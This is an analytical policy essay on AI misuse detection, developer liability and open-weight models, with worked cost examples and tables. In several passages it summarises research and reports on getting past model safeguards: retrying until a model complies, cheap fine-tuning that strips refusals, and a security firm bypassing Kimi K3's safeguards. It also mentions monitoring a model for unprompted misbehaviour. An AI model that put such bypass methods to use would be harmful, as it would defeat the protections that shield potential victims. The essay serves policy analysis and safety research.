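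Part of a harmful operation may not involve AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian campaign that set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, wrote much of what the centre published. OpenAI could ban the organisers' accounts, but it couldn't detect the employees' own research by searching for text that ChatGPT had written.

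Account monitoring works badly when the name on an account doesn't match the person using it. A criminal with a stolen access key sends requests under the name of a company that may have been an honest customer for years. Illicit resellers open accounts and sell access to strangers, so one account can mix the requests of many people. The developer can ban a reseller, but the reseller's customers will then look for another. It can also try to stop banned users from returning, as OpenAI did when it blocked new registrations connected to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Stricter identity checks would make resale more expensive, but they would also put off honest users, and resellers can pay other people to pass the checks.

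Privacy limits what even a well-funded developer can examine. Some business customers use AI models only if the developer doesn't keep their conversations, and privacy law can restrict how long it keeps other users' conversations. A developer that deletes conversations quickly can still block a request for a nerve agent recipe, because it needs to see only that request. It would have much more trouble noticing that six harmless-looking requests over two months were part of one fraud.

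Information about what happened after a flag is the hardest thing to buy. Banks train their scoring systems on disputed payments, but AI developers have no equivalent. If a developer bans a user, it may never learn whether he was committing fraud or writing a novel. It can pay experts to label requests, as Google DeepMind did, but the experts judge only what a request looks like. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their labels were wrong. A classifier trained on such labels will tend to repeat the experts' mistakes, because the developer has no record of actual losses to correct them.

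Appeals give developers a little feedback on whether their bans were correct. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700, or 3 percent. Like YouTube's figures on disputed copyright claims, these numbers don't show how many of the original decisions were wrong. The reviewer may have no better evidence than the person who imposed the ban, and appeals provide no information about misusers Anthropic never banned.

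Liability could improve this information as well as pay for detection. Each successful claim would link a particular conversation to a loss, giving the developer the kind of label that banks get from card disputes. But claims would take months or years to arrive, and most would come from crimes that victims can trace, such as shootings and large hacks. Banks could provide fraud labels much sooner by sending developers the scam messages that customers report, even without a law making developers pay for the losses.

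### Why developers already pay for detection

Developers' total spending on misuse detection isn't public, but some of the costs they accept are clearly large. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. The delay may have cost it more than years of reviewers' wages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also monitors Astra for unprompted misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools, "with significant compute cost". This monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model rather than by criminals, but it shows that OpenAI will pay for large-scale monitoring when it considers the danger serious.

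Companies give public-spirited reasons for this work. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services, and OpenAI's own safety policy required stronger safeguards before the company released a model as good at hacking as Astra. A company could weaken such a policy if it became too expensive, but would have to explain the change to its staff, customers and increasingly suspicious governments. The companies already face lawsuits, including those over Tumbler Ridge, so their current spending doesn't show how much they would spend if they expected never to pay for misuse losses.

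Developers have direct financial reasons to catch some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's threat report covers illicit distillation, in which someone uses a large number of Claude's answers to train a competing model without permission. Anthropic is the victim, so it bears the loss even if no law makes it pay. The only misuse in the report that involved Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, was a case of distillation. This may be because Anthropic looks especially hard for distillation, but people who want to copy a model would also choose the best one.

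Those financial reasons are weakest for ordinary fraud, where the losses fall on strangers and are too small to make the news. Developers do pursue some fraudsters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of romance scams and other frauds, and Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps. But these were organised operations, which leave more evidence and make better case studies than one man with a $20 subscription. Liability would strengthen a developer's motives most in cases like his, but those are also the cases where the developer has the least information.

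### What outsiders cannot verify

AI developers' threat reports show that they find real criminals, but not what proportion they find. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common each crime is. The number of banned accounts is also hard to interpret, because it rises if misuse increases, detection improves, or a developer becomes stricter.

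Anthropic also says that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and credits safeguards that greatly reduce those models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. An outsider who has only the published report can't tell whether the safeguards were the reason, whether criminals used the older models because they were cheaper or easier to get, or whether Anthropic missed the activity.

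Checking how much a model contributed is just as difficult. Anthropic tries to estimate how much Claude helped in each cyber case from the speed, scale and depth of the operation. Its investigators can see which tasks Claude performed, but they have to guess what the attackers would have managed without it. Anthropic also has reasons to present its models as powerful and its safeguards as effective, and readers can't see the conversations behind either judgement.

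Outside testers can verify more when a developer gives them access. British and American government institutes have attacked versions of Anthropic's classifier system, and SecureBio could compare Astra with and without its safeguards. Such tests show how a system responds to requests the testers wrote, but not how many honest customers it blocks each day or whether the developer's investigators would notice a fraud ring that had behaved carefully for six months.

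Courts would need some of this information to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could report its spending, staffing and number of bans, and could estimate its false positives by having reviewers check a sample of flagged conversations. It would struggle to say how much fraud it had missed, since most victims never tell it about their losses.

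## Open-weight models and the limits of developer liability

A developer can watch for misuse only while people's requests pass through its own computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and alter. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't monitor the people who use the copies, even if it has to pay for all the losses they cause. Liability can still influence whether it publishes the weights and what it does to the model before release.

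### What a developer gives up

If the man who wrote the fake bank messages had downloaded a model to his own computer instead of using a chatbot, no company would have received his requests. No misuse classifier would have scored them, and he would have had no account to ban. Even if the developer learned how people were misusing the model and trained a safer version, the man could keep using the old one. The woman who lost $5,000 could not demand logs of his requests, because no company would have them.

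According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer permanently loses these options when it releases a model's weights. It then has to rely on whatever it built into the model, mainly training to refuse harmful requests. Refusals did little to slow AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got it to comply by trying again a few times.

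Users can also remove refusals by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. For every model, at least one method greatly increased compliance with harmful requests while lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. Such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). One skilled person can then publish the altered copy, so a fraudster doesn't need to know how to fine-tune.

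### The decision to release

Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that releasing a model's weights is worth 30 to its developer, perhaps because businesses will pay for help in using it. Misuse of the copies will cause expected losses of 100. For 5, the developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which would cut those losses to 60. If its borne share is *s*, it expects to gain

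30 − 100 × *s* from an unfiltered release, or

25 − 60 × *s* from a filtered one,

and nothing if it withholds the model. Filtering saves the developer 40 × *s*, so it is worth the 5 once *s* is above 12.5 percent. Above about 42 percent, even the filtered release loses money.

| Borne share | Gain from unfiltered release | Gain from filtered release | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 25 | Releases unfiltered |
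| 10% | 20 | 19 | Releases unfiltered |
| 20% | 10 | 13 | Releases filtered |
| 40% | −10 | 1 | Releases filtered |
| 50% | −20 | −5 | Withholds |
| 100% | −70 | −35 | Withholds |

The developer of an open-weight model would not pay for monitoring, whatever share of misuse losses it had to bear, because it would have nothing to monitor. After the release, it cannot reduce the losses from copies already in circulation. A law that made it pay for those losses retroactively would only transfer money to victims.

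In practice, the developer may bear too small a share of misuse losses to justify the cost of filtering. The share was 10 percent in the earlier tracing example, and a download leaves less evidence than an account on a hosted service. At 10 percent, this developer releases the model unfiltered.

A negligence rule could work better at low shares. Filtering costs 5 and prevents 40 of losses, so a court using Learned Hand's test would consider a developer careless for skipping it. If a developer that filtered owed nothing, it would gain 25 from a filtered release whatever its share, so it would have no reason to withhold the model. It would choose to filter once *s* was above 5 percent. But if a careless developer owed only for the 40 that filtering would have prevented, that threshold would return to 12.5 percent.

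Withholding a model can be worse for society than releasing it, because a developer that gives its model away collects little of the benefit. If other people would gain 80 from the model, a filtered release would leave society 45 better off (25 + 80 − 60), yet a developer that bore every loss would withhold it. If others would gain less than 35, society would be better off without the release. The developer might instead host the model and sell access to it. Liability could then give the developer a reason to monitor use again, but users could no longer run the model privately or adapt it freely.

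### How well safeguards survive tampering

Filtering the training data lasts longer than refusal training because it tries to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on biology. A keyword search cleared about 92 percent of documents, and a small classifier could then check the rest. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. The study tested for dangerous knowledge with harmless questions related to biological weapons.

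The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the removed knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after training could withstand.

The attack was still cheap, at around $100 for about 17 hours on two processors, assuming each costs $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data would be a bigger obstacle, because the public dataset they used and its related tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be much harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur working alone, but it is less likely to stop a government or a well-funded group.

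A newer method trains the model to be worse at a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With their largest model, which had about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

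These figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in the biology experiment. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text, and a model may get better at prediction before it has learnt many facts. Even 2.09 million tokens, or perhaps 20 books, is only about 0.01 percent of the text used to train the larger model.

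Results from small models also may not hold for the most capable ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents became more effective as models grew. But it warns that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. A second defence helped with this, but no combination they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. They point out that someone who can already find the right passage may gain little from the model.

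Filtering works much better for specialised knowledge than for ordinary skills. A fraudster needs fluent prose and a rough idea of how banks write to their customers, and a developer couldn't remove those abilities without ruining the model. The example's fall in losses from 100 to 60 is therefore far too optimistic for fraud. If filtering achieved nothing, the developer would release the model when its share was below 30 percent and withhold it above that, and liability would not make the released model any safer.

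Few developers have shown that they test how well their models resist tampering. According to *Open Technical Problems*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. A negligence rule could encourage more of these tests, which cost little compared with training a model, although a victim could later use the results against the developer in court.

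### The argument over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had been weighing action against open models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urges policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list.

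The letter's signatories admit that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. A hospital, for example, could use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in its network without sending the details to another company. They also argue that many researchers can find and fix problems in an open model, while a closed one may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. AISI's experience supports part of this, since some of its safety research requires access to weights.

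Dario Amodei did not sign for Anthropic. In a reply on Anthropic's website, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated banning open models. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that would take years to defend against. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release and to use the results to judge how dangerous each one is. According to Fortune (2026), he argued in August that rules could "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks.

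Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or hosting used to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones.

The letter's case is stronger for hacking than for biology, because a company can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours of finding it. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

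The programmer antirez replied to Amodei that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks because the first serious incident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory. That may be right about accidents, but it is weak evidence about how much damage people could do on purpose with a downloaded model.

The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Liability fits that principle better than a ban, since a developer pays only after someone has suffered a loss. But by then nobody can withdraw the weights. Liability can prevent such losses only if the developer foresees them and expects to pay.

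### Hosts, cloud providers and modifiers

Many people use open-weight models through a paid host instead of downloading them. The host can see their requests, so making it liable could lead to monitoring that developer liability cannot. Other businesses between the developer and the misuser could also bear some of the losses.

| Who could pay | What it can see | What it could do | Main difficulty |
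|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Requests, answers and accounts | Run classifiers and ban users | Misusers can run the model themselves |
| Cloud provider that rents out computers | Payment details, network traffic and complaints | Check identities and act on reports | It doesn't normally inspect what customers run |
| Firm that builds a product on the model | Conversations in its own product | Test and monitor the product | A small firm may be unable to pay |
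| Person who publishes an altered copy | Almost nothing after publication | Keep safeguards in place | Often anonymous, with few assets |
| Website that distributes weights | Uploaded models and their descriptions | Remove models advertised for crime | Copies can appear elsewhere |

A liable host would also care which models it offered. Suppose an unfiltered model would earn a host $10 million a year and lead to $4 million in claims, while a filtered one would earn $9 million and lead to $1 million. Without liability, the host would offer the unfiltered model. If it had to pay the claims, it would make $8 million from the filtered model and $6 million from the unfiltered one. Developers that wanted hosts to carry their models would then have a reason to filter, even if no victim could sue the developers themselves.

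When a customer installs an open-weight model on a rented computer, the cloud provider may see heavy processor use but not the messages the model writes, which makes misuse harder for it to detect. Strict liability could lead the provider to refuse small or unfamiliar customers. A duty to act on reports of misuse would interfere less with honest customers, but it would not catch misuse that nobody reported.

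Firms that adapt open models can weaken safeguards by accident, and Hossain and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on harmless material can do this. O'Brien and colleagues found that one defence added after training quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, while data filtering was unaffected. A firm can retest its adapted model before selling it, so making it pay if it skips this useful precaution would encourage it to run the test. The same threat would do little to deter an anonymous hobbyist who removes refusals on purpose.

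Under Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents, a court would have to decide whether a developer had "reasonable safeguards" against hacking if anyone could remove them for tens of dollars. Some attackers may not need to alter the model. 葉 reported that Mindgard, a British security firm, bypassed Kimi K3's safeguards and got the model to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and possibly biological weapons.

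### Licences and the EU's open-source exemption

Open-weight licences usually say that the developer provides the model "as is" and accepts no liability. Hyperdimensional recounts that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the 20th century, but that software disclaimers still stand. A licence doesn't bind a fraud victim who never agreed to it, but it matters more between businesses. If a victim wins $1 million from a company that built a chatbot on an open model, the disclaimer may stop the company from recovering any of that from the developer, even if filtering by the developer would have been the cheapest way to prevent the loss.

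The EU's new product liability directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code that people may freely use, modify and redistribute. An open-weight model might not qualify if its developer keeps the training code secret or its licence forbids certain uses.

The developer must also be acting non-commercially. Under the preamble, posting software on an open repository is not in itself commercial. Supplying it for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in return for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A university that gives a model away would probably be exempt. It is less clear whether a company that gives away weights to attract customers to a paid service would be exempt.

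The exemption doesn't cover businesses that put open-source software into their own commercial products. If a defect in an exempt model makes such a product harmful, the victim can claim from the product's manufacturer but not from the model's developer. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it also counts as a manufacturer. These rules give businesses a reason to check the open models they use, but they don't help most fraud victims, who have lost only money.

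### Developers beyond a court's reach

The open-weight models in AISI's study came from Chinese companies. An American victim who won a lawsuit against one of them might be unable to collect the money if the company kept its assets in China. The EU directive lets victims claim from the importer of a foreign product, but a criminal can download weights directly, without an importer. Some developers that courts can reach are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay, so they would still bear only a small share of the losses.

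Liability that reached only some developers could change who releases models without reducing misuse much. If an American developer withheld its weights because it expected to pay, misusers could turn to a comparable Chinese model. Amodei similarly argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals, and that safety testing would have to be global to be effective. Hosts in the victim's country are easier to sue, but they can monitor only the people who use their services.

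### Whether misusers would move to open models

If only the developers of closed models had to pay for misuse losses, better detection might send misusers to open models. Suppose 100 fraudsters use a closed model and each causes $10,000 of losses. Each would cause $8,000 with an open model and $6,000 without AI. The closed model's developer then improves its detection and shuts out 80 of them.

| What the 80 fraudsters do next | Victims' total losses | Fall from $1 million |
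|---|---|---|
| Use an open model | $840,000 | 16% |
| Half use an open model, half work without AI | $760,000 | 24% |
| Work without AI | $680,000 | 32% |
| Give up fraud | $200,000 | 80% |

In every case, the developer records an 80 percent fall, and if it owed victims the whole loss from each fraud committed with its model, its liability would fall by $800,000. It might therefore spend up to $800,000 on detection that saved victims only $160,000.

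Displacement has happened elsewhere. For example, online card fraud rose in several countries after they introduced chip cards. How much to expect with AI depends on how good the alternatives are. For scam messages, an open model that runs on a good laptop is probably enough. Hacking benefits more from the best models, but open ones are catching up. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an evaluation that found an earlier Kimi model competitive with the best closed models on structured security tasks, though worse at discovering and exploiting flaws.

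Detection on closed models can therefore give defenders months to fix weaknesses before open models gain similar capabilities, even if many hackers eventually switch to them. AISI cautions that its results don't apply to other capabilities, so they don't show how long the delay would be for biological weapons.

Attackers are already using open models. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin reported that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers' trade suggests that some attackers still prefer hosted models and will pay to get around their controls.

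Price could explain why attackers chose open models, so the NCSC's report doesn't show that detection drove them there. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less capable. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Much of this hacking evidently doesn't require the best model.

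A sudden change in one company's safeguards would provide a better test. If a closed developer tightened its controls on a known date and misusers moved to open models, hosts of those models should detect a jump in misuse over the following weeks. Police and security firms should also find open models more often on seized computers and in attackers' software. A steady rise that began before the change would point to cheaper or better open models instead. Hosts would have to count misuse separately from total use, because stricter controls would also push honest customers to open models, such as security researchers tired of refusals.

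Researchers could also compare crimes for which open models work well with crimes for which they work badly. If misusers are switching to open models, tighter controls on closed models should reduce victims' losses much more for the crimes that open models handle badly. This comparison requires records from victims, because developers can't tell from their own logs whether a fraudster has switched models or given up.
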